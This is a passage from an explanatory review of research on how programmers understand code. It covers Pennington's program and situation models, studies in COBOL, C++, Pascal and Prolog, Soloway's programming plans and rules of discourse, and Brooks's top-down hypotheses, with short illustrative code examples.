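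The poorest readers talked almost exclusively about either the program world or the domain world. Those who stayed in the program world understood the details of the listing but later made mistakes about anything at a higher level. Readers who stayed in the domain world guessed the program's purpose from scraps of code and made many errors about it. A few produced what Pennington called "rather fanciful stories" about what was going on.

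A reader who can describe every step of the code but not the reasons for them may well know that something is missing. A reader who has invented a story about the code is less likely to notice the problem, because the story has no obvious gap and nothing contradicts it unless the reader returns to the code.

Pennington described the recordings in more detail in a separate paper. By Good's account, she looked for episodes in which something in the code prompted a hypothesis about the domain, and compared three readers. The one who stayed in the program world simulated the program and made almost no such connections. The cross-referencing reader made them regularly. The reader who stayed in the domain world also made many, but on very little evidence and without checking them against the code. Both of these last two readers related the code to the domain, so that habit alone did not distinguish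 good readers from bad ones.

The same paper sorted the programmers into three groups by the content of their summaries. Most of the better readers were in the cross-referencing group, whose summaries mixed details, program-level statements and domain statements, and people in this group made fewer errors. Good objects that more than half of the statements in the "domain" group's summaries were vague and only a little over 20 per cent were about the domain, compared with over 30 per cent in the cross-referencing group. The "domain" group therefore did badly at least partly because it included people who had not understood the program, and Good suspects that readers who really concentrated on the domain would have scored much better.

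It's also unclear whether cross-referencing improves comprehension or results from it. Cross-referencing plausibly helps people catch mistakes, and Pennington's recordings include people using it for that. But a reader who already understands the code will find it easier to relate it to the building, and someone who is lost in the listing may have no attention left for the cables. To find out, researchers would have to get some readers to cross-reference and others not to. Pennington only observed what people chose to do, and only half of the 40 talked aloud.

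### What changed after the modification

Neither of Pennington's original hypotheses predicted the reversal. To explain it, she turned to van Dijk and Kintsch's distinction between the textbase and the situation model. On her account, readers first build a program model, which is mainly procedural because programs in languages like COBOL are organised that way. Later, given enough time and a reason, they build a situation model in terms of cables and space, which makes the program's functions easier to understand. One would expect this order from text theory, in which the situation model depends on the textbase because the text supplies the events that need explaining.

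Pennington described the explanation as speculative. She proposed it after seeing the results, so they cannot also test it. She also suggested a prediction that could test it: if the explanation is right, documentation that explains the domain and connects the program's procedures to it might allow readers to build both models at once.

The main evidence that function belongs with the situation model is the vocabulary of the summaries Pennington collected before the modification. She could not analyse the second set in the same way, because the programmers referred back to their first summaries and mostly described their changes. She therefore had no measure of whether they talked more about cables after the modification than before it.

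The reversal appears only in the answers to questions, and a question about function need not be about the domain. One of Pennington's example questions is whether the program creates a report of point numbers that exceed a variable called `DESIGN-INDEX`. A reader could answer it correctly without thinking about a building. Better answers to such questions show that the programmers had learned more about what the program produces, but the study doesn't establish whether they had also formed a mental model of the building.

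Tenenberg (1996), in *Virtual machines and program comprehension*, goes further and doubts that anyone can sort programmers' statements into program and domain. He asks why "read in the cable file" should count as procedural and "computing area for cable accesses" as functional, when both name operations on data. He argues more broadly that large programs have many levels. For example, adding and removing items is the domain for someone writing a stack, a structure that returns the most recently stored item first, but it is part of the program for someone using the stack to search a network.

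This seems right about layered software, but it weakens Study Two less than Tenenberg suggests. The program in that study dealt with cables, which exist outside any computer, and it was short enough to have few layers. Some statements would still be hard to classify. The more practical problem is that, according to Good, Pennington's published account of the classification is too sketchy for anyone else to repeat it.

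The cause of the reversal is also unclear. Between the two sets of questions, every programmer spent more time with the program and worked on a modification, and Pennington had no comparison group that only kept studying. She argued that the task mattered, not just the time, because the programmers who talked aloud had the same amount of time as the silent group and showed a stronger reversal. This suggests that time wasn't the only factor. But talking aloud is different from modifying a program, and the extra time could still explain the silent group's reversal.

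The modification task gave programmers a reason to learn some things about the program and not others. To add an output file and a list of exceptions, they had to know what the program already produced and where the values came from. After half an hour of this work, they would answer questions about those things well, perhaps without having reorganised their memory of the whole program.

The questions may also have contributed. Each question on the second list had a similar one on the first, so by the second test the programmers had some idea of what Pennington wanted to know. Each list had only about five questions of each kind, and she does not report swapping the lists for half of the participants. If the control-flow questions on the second list were harder, that would look like a loss of knowledge about control flow. A real loss would be odd, since the programmers had spent half an hour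 working on the program.

### Procedural languages, short programs and closed listings

Both experiments used languages in which the programmer writes out the steps the computer will follow. Good argues that this may have produced the main result, since COBOL and FORTRAN make control flow more prominent than other kinds of information. When she later gave novices programs in small visual languages, those using a language that displayed data flow were more accurate on data flow than on control flow.

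Pennington recognised that the text, the language and the programmers' training all drew attention to procedure. If function had still dominated, as she originally expected, she could have argued that people naturally think about programs in terms of function. Since procedure dominated, she could not tell whether the cause was the human mind or the languages and training. As evidence for the mind, she cited one study in which people learning to operate devices organised what they remembered by procedure, whether or not the instructions were organised that way. Her own comparison of COBOL and FORTRAN suggested that the form of the text matters too.

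The programs were also short and, in Tenenberg's view, flat, with few named routines that would let a reader grasp what a block does without reading it. He compares two versions of code that tests for a win at noughts and crosses. One has loops with variables called `rw` and `riw`, which the reader has little choice but to work through. The other calls routines named `row_win` and `column_win`, so the reader can begin from the purpose. *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) reports that experts modifying a more complex program worked upwards from the statements only where the code was directly relevant, or where their hypotheses about it were missing, inadequate or failing. To the extent that Pennington anticipated this kind of objection, she replied that real programs also contain stretches whose surroundings explain little, and that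 people must read those in much the same way as her segments.

Finally, the programmers answered every question from memory, so the experiments measured what they had retained. A working programmer who is unsure about a loop can look at it again. For this reason Pennington did not think the high error rates in Study Two were alarming in themselves, even though the participants were the kind of people who maintain software for banks and defence systems. She would have been more worried if the programmers had been confident in their wrong answers. She had not measured their confidence, but after listening to the ones who talked aloud, she suspected that some of them were confident even when they were wrong.

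## What the situation model contains and when it is built

Pennington proposed that readers build a program model first and a situation model later. Researchers who later tested other languages and readers sometimes found this order and sometimes the reverse. Some of the conflict reflects real differences between readers, but some arises because researchers define the situation model as containing different things. Heinonen and colleagues list poorly defined constructs among the problems in research on programmers' mental models, and the situation model is a clear example.

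### Three definitions

Pennington put detailed operations and control flow in the program model. She put data flow and function, ideally understood in real-world terms, in the situation model, which she also called the domain model.

Burkhardt and colleagues defined the situation model for object-oriented programs. In an object-oriented language such as C++, programmers group data with the routines that use it, in units called *classes*. A university's program might have a `Student` class, and each student in the running program is then an *object* of that class. One class can inherit from another, as `Researcher` inherits the features of `Employee`. The definition keeps data flow and the program's main goals in the situation model and adds objects, the relations between them and the data they supply to each other. It places the job of a single routine in the program model. A question about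 whether the program can create a schedule for next semester therefore concerns the situation model, while a question about whether one routine prints a list and asks the user to choose from it concerns the program model, even though both are about what some code does.

*Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo, 1999) describes the three levels that von Mayrhauser and Vans use. The program model concerns the code, the situation model concerns algorithms in a form that doesn't depend on any programming language, and a separate domain model contains knowledge of the application.

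Suppose a shop's program contains the line `stock = stock - sold`. The definitions would sort a reader's knowledge of it roughly like this:

| What the reader knows | Pennington | Burkhardt and colleagues | Vans and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The line subtracts one variable from another | Program | Program | Program |
| The value of `sold` affects `stock` | Situation | Situation | Situation |
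| The line keeps a running quantity up to date | Situation | Program | Situation |
| Sales reduce the shop's inventory | Situation | Situation | Domain |

The last row is awkward for the three-level scheme, because von Mayrhauser and Vans had earlier used an almost identical line about circuit boards to illustrate the situation model. The choice of definition also changes the results. Vans and colleagues recorded four professionals tracking down faults in programs of at least 40,000 lines, and classified 38 per cent of their actions under the program model, 29 per cent under the situation model and 33 per cent under the domain model. A researcher who merged the last two, as Pennington's definition suggests, would conclude that these programmers worked mostly on the situation model.

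### Sorting routines and compilers

Definitions differ on whether someone reading a routine that sorts any list can form a situation model. If the model is defined by Pennington's kinds of information, the reader can form one, because the routine has a purpose and values move through it. But she also looked at whether people's summaries mentioned the real world, and a sorting routine deals with nothing outside the program.

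Under the object-oriented definition, whether sorting belongs to the situation model or the program model depends on where the routine is. If sorting is all the program does, it is the main goal and belongs to the situation model, but inside a larger program it is the job of one routine and belongs to the program model. A reader could understand the routine in exactly the same way in both cases, which is a good reason not to separate the two models this way.

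Vans and colleagues describe a programmer who notices signs of a sort as switching to the domain model, although sorting is an algorithm that programmers can write in any language and seems to fit the three-level scheme well. They use "domain model" for top-down reading as well as for knowledge of the application, and recognising a sort starts a top-down search for the rest of it. If a level depends both on what readers know and on how they came to know it, cases like this one will belong to two levels.

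Compilers raise a different problem because they translate programs from one language into another, so the things they deal with are themselves loops and variables. When a reader says "it moves the calculation out of the loop", the vocabulary doesn't show whether the reader means a change to the compiler's own code or what the compiler does to another program. The object-oriented definition works better here, because a class that represents a loop in the program being translated would count as an object of the problem. The three-level scheme can also work, since one of the four professionals was repairing an operating system and the researchers counted knowledge of operating systems as knowledge of the application.

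A better test is whether someone could check the answer from the program's input and output, without seeing the code. A user could check this way whether a compiler moves a calculation out of a loop, or whether a sorting routine keeps equal items in their original order. Both are facts about what the program accomplishes, even though neither involves anything outside the computer.

### Where data flow belongs

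By that test, most questions about data flow concern the code, since a user can't see one variable affecting another. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck explain in *An Empirical Study of Novice Program Comprehension* that Pennington still grouped data flow with function because the changes to a program's variables turn its input into its output, and so are closely tied to its goals. Burkhardt and colleagues accept this grouping but acknowledge that data flow is explicit in the code, whereas readers have to infer the program's main goals.

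In the order program, the variable `inactive` affects `average_active`, because the program subtracts it from the number of clients before dividing. But adding a client who orders nothing increases both `clients` and `inactive` by one, so the printed average does not change. Someone who traced only the data flow could reasonably but wrongly believe that inactive clients affect the result.

Some experiments support Pennington's grouping, in which data flow and function belong together. Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck tested 75 students near the end of an introductory C++ course. Each student read three very short object-oriented programs, which used classes, and three in an *imperative* style, which lists the steps for the computer to carry out. After studying each program for two minutes, they answered five questions from memory, one for each of Pennington's kinds of information. On the imperative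 programs, they made fewer errors on operations and control flow than on data flow and function. On the object-oriented programs, they made fewer errors on data flow and function than on control flow.

Good found a similar pattern with her two visual languages, one showing control flow and the other data flow. Readers of the data flow language correctly answered 72 per cent of the questions on data flow and function, compared with 54 per cent for readers of the control flow language. On control flow, operations and state, readers of the data flow language scored 48 per cent and readers of the control flow language 72 per cent. Only the second difference was statistically significant, and the study had 20 participants.

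Good's experiment with Prolog suggests the opposite. Prolog programmers state facts and rules, and the system works out many of the steps needed to answer a query. Good gave 74 first-year students five short Prolog programs with uninformative names and left the code visible while they answered questions. Out of five questions of each kind, they averaged 4.5 correct on control flow, 3.5 on function and 2.8 on data flow. The gap between data flow and function was reliable. Pennington's participants, in contrast, had done well on data flow and badly on function after their first 45 minutes with the cable program.

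Data flow probably resembles function more closely when a question covers more of the program. A reader can see from one line that `sold` affects `stock`, but has to connect several lines to work out what affects a program's final output. Researchers would do better to report data flow separately than to count it automatically as evidence of a situation model.

### Experts and novices reading C++

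Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck ran the most thorough test of Pennington's order in an object-oriented language. They recruited 30 professional C++ programmers and 21 advanced students who knew C but had only basic knowledge of C++. The test used a program of about 550 lines that managed staff, students and courses at a small university, a subject the researchers expected all the participants to know.

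Participants studied the program for 35 minutes and answered 54 yes-or-no questions. They then spent up to 90 minutes on a task and answered 54 more questions. Some documented the program for a future maintainer, while others designed a program for a library and could reuse any of the university code. Participants knew which task was coming when they first studied the program. About half received the two lists of questions in the opposite order, which mattered because one list was harder on the first test.

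Burkhardt and colleagues report these percentages of correct answers:

| Group | Program model, after study | Program model, after task | Situation model, after study | Situation model, after task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, documenting | 60 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| Novices, documenting | 58 | 66 | 68 | 69 |
| Experts, reusing | 56 | 60 | 73 | 76 |
| Novices, reusing | 58 | 54 | 63 | 75 |

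Every group did better on questions about the situation model than on questions about the program model, even on the first test. In 1997, Burkhardt and colleagues took this to mean that the situation model was more developed from an early stage, contrary to Pennington's result. They withdrew the comparison in their 2002 paper because they couldn't establish that the two sets of questions were equally hard.

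The content of the questions is another reason for caution. Two of the situation-model questions were whether the program defined a `Schedule` class and whether `Researcher` inherited from `Employee`. Both facts are explicit in the code, and each class had its own pair of files, so someone could answer the first question just from having looked through the files. In Kintsch and van Dijk's terms, such knowledge seems closer to the textbase than to the situation model.

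In the 1997 analysis, the situation model's whole advantage over the program model came from questions about classes, their relations and the program's goals. Participants averaged 4.7 out of 6 on these questions. They averaged 3.6 on questions about data flow and the exchange of data between objects, about the same as on the program model. If the definition of the situation model had left out class names and inheritance, there might have been no evidence that people built one early. But the questions about goals, which do concern what the program accomplishes, were among those that people answered fastest.

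Changes within each model are safer to interpret, because they don't depend on one set of questions being as hard as the other. Novices who reused code improved from 63 to 75 per cent on the situation model but did not improve on the program model. This resembles the change Pennington saw after her modification task. Her experiment couldn't separate the effect of the task from that of extra time. In this study, though, the novices who documented the program had the same 90 minutes as those who reused code, and their situation-model scores hardly changed. The task therefore seems to matter, though there were only about ten novices in each group.

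No other group showed the same pattern. The participants who documented the program improved overall, with no reliable difference between the models. The experts who reused code may already have known enough about the program's purpose after 35 minutes, or they may have spent the second phase thinking about the library.

Expertise affected the situation model but not the program model. Among the participants who documented the program, experts averaged 78 per cent on the situation model and novices 69 per cent, while both groups averaged 62 per cent on the program model. Their comments differed similarly, with experts writing about 30 each in the files that declare classes and 10 in the files that contain the routines' code. For novices, these figures were almost exactly reversed, and two-thirds of their comments in the code files were about individual lines.

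### Professionals who filled in the details later

A study of professionals is a more direct exception to Pennington's order. Corritore and Wiedenbeck, in *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, gave 15 C programmers and 15 C++ programmers equivalent versions of an airline database, each about 800 lines long. C is a procedural language, so the C version was organised around routines instead of classes. The programmers studied their version for 30 minutes and made a short change, then returned seven to ten days later to make two more.

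They also summarise an earlier comparison of the same kind, in which the two groups knew equally well what the program did and how data flowed through it. The C++ programmers initially knew more about its overall structure and the relations between its objects, but less about its operations and control flow. After modifying the program, they caught up with the C programmers on both. *A comparison of program comprehension by procedural and object-oriented programmers* (Corritore, 1996) likewise reports that the C++ programmers' understanding began closer to the problem domain and became more balanced, while the C programmers' understanding stayed much the same.

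So the details of the program came later in one group, and there was no clear order in the other. The files people opened in the 2000 study are consistent with this. Over the whole experiment, the C programmers opened 70 per cent of the files containing the routines' code, and the C++ programmers opened 54 per cent. The C++ programmers opened more of the documentation, 48 per cent compared with 37 per cent.

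That documentation may have contributed to the result. It included summaries of the program, descriptions of what each module did and charts of the program's structure, so both groups could learn what the program was for before reading any code. The C programmers' results are compatible with Pennington's prediction that such documentation might let readers build both models together, but the study had no comparison group that worked without it.

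### Novices and longer programs

In 1991, Cynthia Corritore and Susan Wiedenbeck repeated much of Pennington's work with 80 novices who were learning Pascal, another procedural language. By Good's account, the novices read programs of 12 to 15 lines and then summarised them and answered questions without seeing the code. They made the fewest errors on questions about operations, followed by control flow, data flow, function and state. Half of the statements in their summaries described procedure and 23 per cent described function.

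The best and poorest readers then studied an 85-line program. Both groups did worst on function. The novices also understood procedure less well in the longer program. The poorest readers did surprisingly badly on operations, and data flow became the most common subject of the summaries. These readers had a program model without much of a situation model, as Pennington's theory predicts for an early stage. But the experiments don't show that the novices would have gone on to build a situation model, because they had no later task or test on the same program.

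Ramalingam and Wiedenbeck's two-minute experiment suggests that object-oriented code helped novices see the purpose of very short programs. Good notes that the students seem to have formed a domain model without the program model that Pennington thought it depended on. However, they made more errors overall on the object-oriented programs (24 per cent) than on the imperative ones (13 per cent). The two sets also contained different programs. One object-oriented program checked whether a car was speeding and had a class called `Car`, while one imperative program added pairs of numbers. Familiar subjects and helpful names might explain some of the students' success in seeing the programs' purpose.

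Even then, the benefit was uneven. On the object-oriented programs, the best quarter of the students got fewer than 2 per cent of the function questions wrong, while the poorest quarter got 39 per cent wrong. The benefit also seems to fade as programs get longer. In *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, Chattratichart and Kuljis describe a later comparison in which novices reading long programs formed a program model in both C++ and Pascal, and the Pascal group did 15 per cent better overall.

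Studies of Prolog might have shown how people understand code in a language that puts less emphasis on the order of steps. In a 1991 study, Bergantz and Hassell recorded three professionals as they read a Prolog program to prepare to change it. The programmers talked first about data structures and later about function, which the researchers took as support for Pennington. But Good doubts that talk about data structures shows a procedural understanding, and notes that the three programmers differed in experience.

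*Novices and Program Comprehension* (Good, Brna and Cox, 1997) reports that students found control flow easiest even in Prolog. Of their summaries, 45 per cent were procedural and 38 per cent functional, a larger functional share than Pennington or the Pascal study had found. The language may have shifted what students described without removing their preference for procedure. Almost all of them already knew a procedural language, and the control flow questions may have been easier than the others. One asked whether the program went through every element of a list, and "yes" is a safe guess for most programs of that type.

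### Why the order varies

The programming language explains part of the disagreement. Procedural code makes the sequence of steps prominent, and class names make the objects of the problem prominent, so readers learn different things first. But readers have also been trained in particular languages. When Chattratichart and Kuljis surveyed 131 first-year computing students, 74 per cent of the languages they had previously learned were procedural. If these students prefer control flow, that can't show how people would read code without such training.

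The studies also gave readers very different amounts of time per line. Pennington's professionals had 45 minutes for 200 lines, or about four lines a minute. The readers of the university program had to cover about 16 lines a minute, and those of the airline program about 27. People reading at that speed will probably look at names, declarations and documentation, and skip many loops, which could produce an early situation model in any language. Reading speed can't be the whole explanation, because the C programmers read the airline program at the same speed as the C++ programmers and still learned more about its operations and control flow.

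Whether programmers build a situation model depends on their expertise and their task. Experienced programmers can infer a program's purpose from a few classes or familiar patterns, whereas a novice may need a task that requires knowing the purpose, such as adapting the university program for a library. Someone who already knows the application can start from that knowledge instead. Vans and colleagues therefore assume that a programmer can start at whatever level seems convenient.

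Together, the studies suggest that Pennington's order depends on the conditions under which people read code. It is most likely when they read unfamiliar procedural code closely, with little documentation and no immediate need to use it. Under other conditions, readers can learn what a program is for before they know the order in which it runs. At that point they may have only a well-informed guess, since a class called `Schedule` can suggest that a program makes timetables without showing that it makes them correctly. They still have to read the code to confirm the guess, so they need some knowledge of the program before they can form a reliable situation model, even if they formed their first one without it.

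## Programming plans and the conventions experts rely on

Experienced programmers often know what a piece of code is for before they have read all of it. In the 1980s, Elliot Soloway and his colleagues at Yale proposed that experts approach a new program with knowledge of many plans and of the conventions for combining them. Pennington's priming experiment counted against the idea that plans organise a reader's memory of a program, but readers could still use plans to work out what code does.

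### What a plan contains

A plan in this theory is more than a familiar piece of code. According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, it includes roles for data objects, operations, tests and other plans, along with constraints on what can fill each role. Researchers usually call these roles *slots*. Détienne, in *Expert Programming Knowledge*, gives the plan for a counter, which has roughly these slots:

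| Slot | What fills it |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Counts how often something happens |
| Type of value | A whole number |
| Starting value | Usually 0 |
| Update | Adds 1 to the same variable |
| Context | A loop |

Many slots have a typical filler, which a reader assumes unless the code shows otherwise. Détienne showed experienced programmers Pascal programs one instruction at a time and asked what they expected to come next. Seeing `I := 1` could be enough for them to predict `I := I + 1` and a loop around it.

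Larger plans contain smaller ones. Davies (1992), in *Knowledge restructuring and the development of expertise in computer programming*, reproduces a program that averages a list of numbers, with 99999 marking the end of the list. In plainer notation, and without its message for an empty list, it has ten lines:

```
 1  count = 0
 2  sum = 0
 3  read number
 4  while number is not 99999:
 5      sum = sum + number
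 6      count = count + 1
 7      read number
 8  if count > 0:
 9      average = sum / count
10      print average
```

Lines 1 and 6 form a counter, and lines 2 and 5 form a running total. Lines 3 and 7 supply each new number. The division plan on line 9 has slots for a sum and a count, which must cover the same numbers. Line 8 prevents division by zero.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans also distinguish plans by how general they are. A *strategic plan* is an overall approach, such as going through the data once and leaving the division until the end. A *tactical plan* is a local method, such as a running-total loop that stops at a marker value. Neither depends on a programming language. An *implementation plan* carries out the method in a particular language. For example, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold considered `while` the most appropriate way to write this loop in Pascal.

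All of these are programming plans. *Domain plans* contain knowledge of the problem area, so a programmer working on car-design software would have plans with slots for engines and doors. Tiemens argues in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* (1989) that the formal structure that makes programming plans good at describing code also makes them poor at describing higher-level relationships, such as how the work of invoicing is divided into functions.

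### The rules of discourse

Soloway and Ehrlich called the conventions *rules of discourse*, by analogy with the rules people follow in conversation. These rules let a reader learn something from choices that don't change what the program does. For example, Tiemens writes that a reader can assume a variable called `UserSelection` has more to do with input than one called `SquareRoot`. The table lists six of the rules, each with an example of code that breaks the rule but would still run correctly.

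| Rule | Code that breaks it |
| --- | --- |
| A variable's name reflects its function | `least_letter` holds the letter nearest the end of the alphabet |
| A program updates a variable in the same way as it initialises it | An assignment sets `num` to 0, and a read statement then changes it |
| There is no dead code | The order program calculates `average_all` and never uses it |
| If a program tests for a condition, the condition could be true | A program checks whether a count of clients is negative |
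| Code does not do two jobs at once in a way that isn't obvious | A counter starts at −1 to make up for an extra pass through the loop |
| `if` is for something that happens at most once, `while` for something that may repeat | A `while` loop reduces a number to its maximum, which takes only one pass |

The following program gives the same results as the averaging program above but breaks the rule about doing two jobs at once:

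```
 1  count = -1
 2  sum = -99999
 3  repeat:
 4      read number
 5      sum = sum + number
 6      count = count + 1
 7  until number is 99999
 8  if count > 0:
 9      average = sum / count
10      print average
```

This loop counts the end marker and adds it to the sum. The unusual starting values cancel out both mistakes, so the program correctly prints 15 for the numbers 10 and 20. A reader who recognised the counter and running total and assumed both started at zero would expect it to print 33,343.

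### Soloway and Ehrlich's two experiments

If experts rely on plans and conventions, unconventional code should take away much of their advantage over novices. Soloway and Ehrlich tested this with pairs of short programs, one conventional and one unconventional. Both programs in every pair ran, and according to Davies most pairs computed the same values. Earlier studies had often compared normal programs with programs whose lines were in random order, so they could show only that experts do badly on code that makes no sense.

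In the first experiment, novices and advanced programmers saw programs with a line missing and filled in whatever they thought completed the program best. Nobody told them what the programs were for. One program, again in plainer notation, printed ten numbers and their square roots:

```
num = 0                  (unconventional version only)
repeat 10 times:
    __________
    if num < 0: num = -num
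    print num, square root of num
```

The missing line is `read num`. In the conventional version, the test for negative numbers is a good clue, because a program needs it only when the input values are unpredictable. The unconventional version's extra first line suggests that the program changes `num` by assignment, perhaps by adding one each time. But then `num` could never be negative and the test would be pointless, so the program breaks a convention whichever line the reader chooses.

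Overall, the advanced programmers filled in 61 per cent of the blanks correctly and the novices 48 per cent. The advanced programmers did significantly better on the conventional programs, but on the unconventional ones their accuracy fell to about the novices' level and the groups did not differ significantly. Détienne adds that experts tended to give the conventional answer even when the program required something else. This is better evidence for the theory than the fall in accuracy, because experts who were just confused would have had no reason to favour the conventional answer.

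However, the experiment measured what programmers expect in a gap, which isn't quite the same as how well they understand code they can see. Someone who filled the gap in the square root program with `num = num + 1` would not have given the intended line, but the program would still run and print the square roots of the numbers from 1 to 10.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing complete programs, and only experts took part. They saw each program three times and tried to recall it word for word, adding to or correcting their answer after the second and third viewings. Soloway and Ehrlich focused on the few *critical lines* that made a program conventional or unconventional. People usually recall the most typical members of a category first, so experts who had stored a program as plans should recall the critical lines of the conventional version early. They did, and they also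 recalled more critical lines from the conventional version than from the unconventional one. These results concern memory for exact wording, though, and a programmer might understand an unusual line but still misremember it.

Davies objects that plan theory uses plans both to explain expertise and to measure it, and that Soloway and Ehrlich had no independent measure of who was an expert. This objection weakens their comparison between groups of programmers more than their comparison between versions of the code, because the same kind of programmer did worse when the code broke the conventions.

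Another possibility is that the unconventional programs were more complicated. Soloway, Ehrlich and Black tested this on three versions of one program, two of which broke rules of discourse. As Davies reports, a standard measure based on the number of operators and operands gave all three the same score. An analysis of their propositions, adapted from Kintsch and van Dijk's work on prose, didn't distinguish them either. At least for that program, the versions that broke the rules did not differ from the conventional one in size or nesting.

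### Plans, languages and training

Soloway's group regarded most plans as independent of any language. A running total is the same idea in Pascal as in BASIC, so experts in either language should recognise it. But nearly all the early evidence came from Pascal and similar languages.

Davies describes in detail an experiment that David Gilmore and Thomas Green published in 1988. Experienced programmers in both languages looked for errors in programs with different visual cues. Some programs used indentation to show control flow, some gave each plan its own colour, some did both and some did neither. There were four kinds of error: surface slips such as a missing quotation mark, errors in control flow, errors in a plan such as updating the wrong variable, and errors in how control flow and plans fitted together.

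For the Pascal programmers, the results matched Gilmore and Green's predictions from plan theory. Indentation helped them find control-flow errors, colour helped with plan errors, and the two together helped with errors that involved both. The colours did not help the BASIC programmers with any kind of error, and even in Pascal they helped only with tasks that involved plans. Gilmore and Green concluded that plans are not the underlying structure of a programming problem, because an expert who could see that structure more clearly should do better at everything.

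They attributed the difference to the languages. Pascal has a rich vocabulary that helps a reader see what each statement is for, whereas in BASIC the same statement might initialise a variable or update it. They also compared programming with chess, where attack and defence are part of the game however someone learns it. If plans were part of the problem in the same way, experts should have them regardless of how they were taught.

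Davies tested BASIC programmers and found that those who had learned structured programming benefited from cues to plans, much as the Pascal programmers had. Those without this training did not, and control-flow cues affected them more. So the language alone cannot explain Gilmore and Green's result, though Davies's finding does not support the idea of universal plans any more than theirs does.

A defender of plan theory could reply that BASIC experts might use plans that the colours didn't pick out. There is also some evidence that people carry plans from one language to another. Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (1992), in *An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language*, studied novices who knew some Pascal and found that differences in plan structure could predict their problems with a new language. If the novices had been learning only new syntax, these differences shouldn't have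 mattered. But when the new language was very different from the ones they knew, they tended to do better by building new plans than by retrieving old ones.

The claim that plans are universal looks wrong, or at least much too strong. All of these results, including Gilmore and Green's, fit the more modest claim that many programmers learn plans and use them when reading. So does another of Davies's experiments, in which intermediate programmers noticed plan violations as reliably as experts but took much longer. If intermediates already know the plans, further expertise must partly mean using them more efficiently.

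### Stored plans or familiar code

Experts may also do well on conventional code simply because it looks familiar. They have seen `sum = 0` followed by `sum = sum + number` many times, and could fill in a missing line without thinking about its purpose. Soloway and Ehrlich's experiments can't rule this out, because their conventional programs were also the more familiar ones.

Familiarity could also explain some of the evidence for plans. In one of Détienne's studies, programmers read a program whose counter was called `J` and then recalled the name as `I`. Détienne took this as a sign that they had stored the variable's role and forgotten its name. But `I` is a very common name for a counter, so familiarity would produce the same mistake.

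Familiarity with common sequences of code doesn't as easily explain the effect of Gilmore and Green's colours. The colours linked lines that could be far apart, without changing the wording of the programs, and they helped Pascal programmers with plan errors in particular. In a study by Robert Rist that Détienne describes, programmers divided programs into groups of lines that "did the same thing". Experts grouped the lines almost entirely by plan, while novices used a mixture of plans and syntax. But the instruction encouraged programmers to think about purpose, and they relied less on plans when the programs were complex.

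Soloway's group also built a program called PROUST, which looked for errors in students' work by matching it against a library of plans. Davies reports a trial on 206 student solutions to a single problem. PROUST fully analysed 81 per cent of them and correctly identified 562 of the 598 errors they contained. This suggests that plans describe student programs well. It is weaker evidence of how people read code, because PROUST was given a description of the problem and the goals that a solution should achieve.

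Together, the studies give good evidence that experts, at least in Pascal, can see which lines serve the same purpose and expect code to follow conventions. There is less evidence that they do this using stored structures made of slots and fillers.

### What plans contribute to each model

Plans help a reader build a situation model by connecting statements that are far apart. In the averaging program, a reader can learn almost nothing from line 2 alone, but can recognize it as part of an average when they connect it with lines 5 and 9. A reader who also has a suitable domain plan can then understand the result as an average order or an average mark. The maintainer in Letovsky and Soloway's study who copied the line that counted changes had seen only one part of a scattered plan.

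The effect on the program model is less straightforward. A reader who recognises a running total can assume that it starts at zero and changes inside the loop. This assumption saves time and is usually right, but it adds operations to the program model that the reader has inferred and never checked. That helps to explain why the experts in one of Détienne's studies overlooked errors where they strongly expected the correct value. Domain plans can have a similar effect. After studying a stock management program, one of Détienne's participants recalled a separate routine for creating files, although the program had none.

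Plans are also a poor guide to how parts of a program affect one another. Détienne and Soloway asked experts to fill in missing lines while thinking aloud, and found that the experts worked through programs with actual values when they wanted to check for unexpected interactions. They typically did this with programs that computed an average, whether or not the code was conventional. Détienne and Soloway suggest that experts have learned from experience to be wary of a counter inside a loop. They know from the counter plan that the variable goes up by one on each pass, but they have to trace the loop to find out whether it makes one pass too many.

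## Top-down comprehension, hypotheses and beacons

A reader who knows hundreds of plans still has to decide which ones to look for in a given program. Ruven Brooks proposed in a 1978 essay that a guess about the program's purpose directs this search, and he developed the idea in a 1983 paper. Wyrich traces the "top-down model" of comprehension to the 1983 paper, where Brooks also first used the word "beacon".

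### From a file name to a line of code

Brooks thought of programming as translation through a series of *knowledge domains*, each with its own objects and operations. The programmer starts from a problem in the world and ends with code, and a reader has to reconstruct the steps between them. Von Mayrhauser and Vans illustrate this with inventory. Physical goods have a size, a cost and a quantity. The programmer needs some accounting to know that the cost of holding them includes overheads such as storage, some mathematics to calculate that cost, and a programming language to express the calculation.

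Suppose a reader opens a file called `inventory_cost` and finds this:

```
1  total = 0
2  for each item in stock:
3      unit = item.price + item.volume * RATE
4      amount = unit * item.quantity
5      if item.age > 365: amount = amount / 2
6      total = total + amount
7  print total
```

The file name is enough to produce what Brooks called the *primary hypothesis*, in this case that the program calculates what a company's stock cost. That is too general to check against any one line, so the reader derives more specific hypotheses from it:

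| Domain | Hypothesis |
| --- | --- |
| Inventory | The program goes through the goods and uses the cost and quantity of each |
| Accounting | The cost of an item includes storage as well as the price |
| Mathematics | The program multiplies each unit cost by a quantity and adds up the results |
| Programming | There is a running total inside a loop |

The last hypothesis concerns something visible in the code. The reader scans for a loop and an addition, finds them on lines 2 and 6, and *binds* the hypothesis to those lines and to line 1. Binding means treating the lines as explained. The reader then returns to an unchecked hypothesis, such as the one about storage, and binds it to line 3. The reader's purpose affects which hypotheses they check. Someone who only has to fix the format of the printed figure may go straight to line 7.

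In Brooks's theory, a reader has fully understood a program after binding every hypothesis to code and every piece of code to a hypothesis. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list three ways this can fail, and all three can happen with this program. The reader might expect the overheads to include insurance and find no code for it. The expression `item.volume * RATE` could equally be a storage charge or a delivery charge. And no hypothesis so far explains why line 5 halves the amount for goods more than a year old.

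To settle the question about `RATE`, the reader must find where the program sets it. Tiemens points out that the language affects how hard this kind of check is. A Pascal constant declaration fixes a value for the whole program, whereas a COBOL reader must also make sure that no later line changes it.

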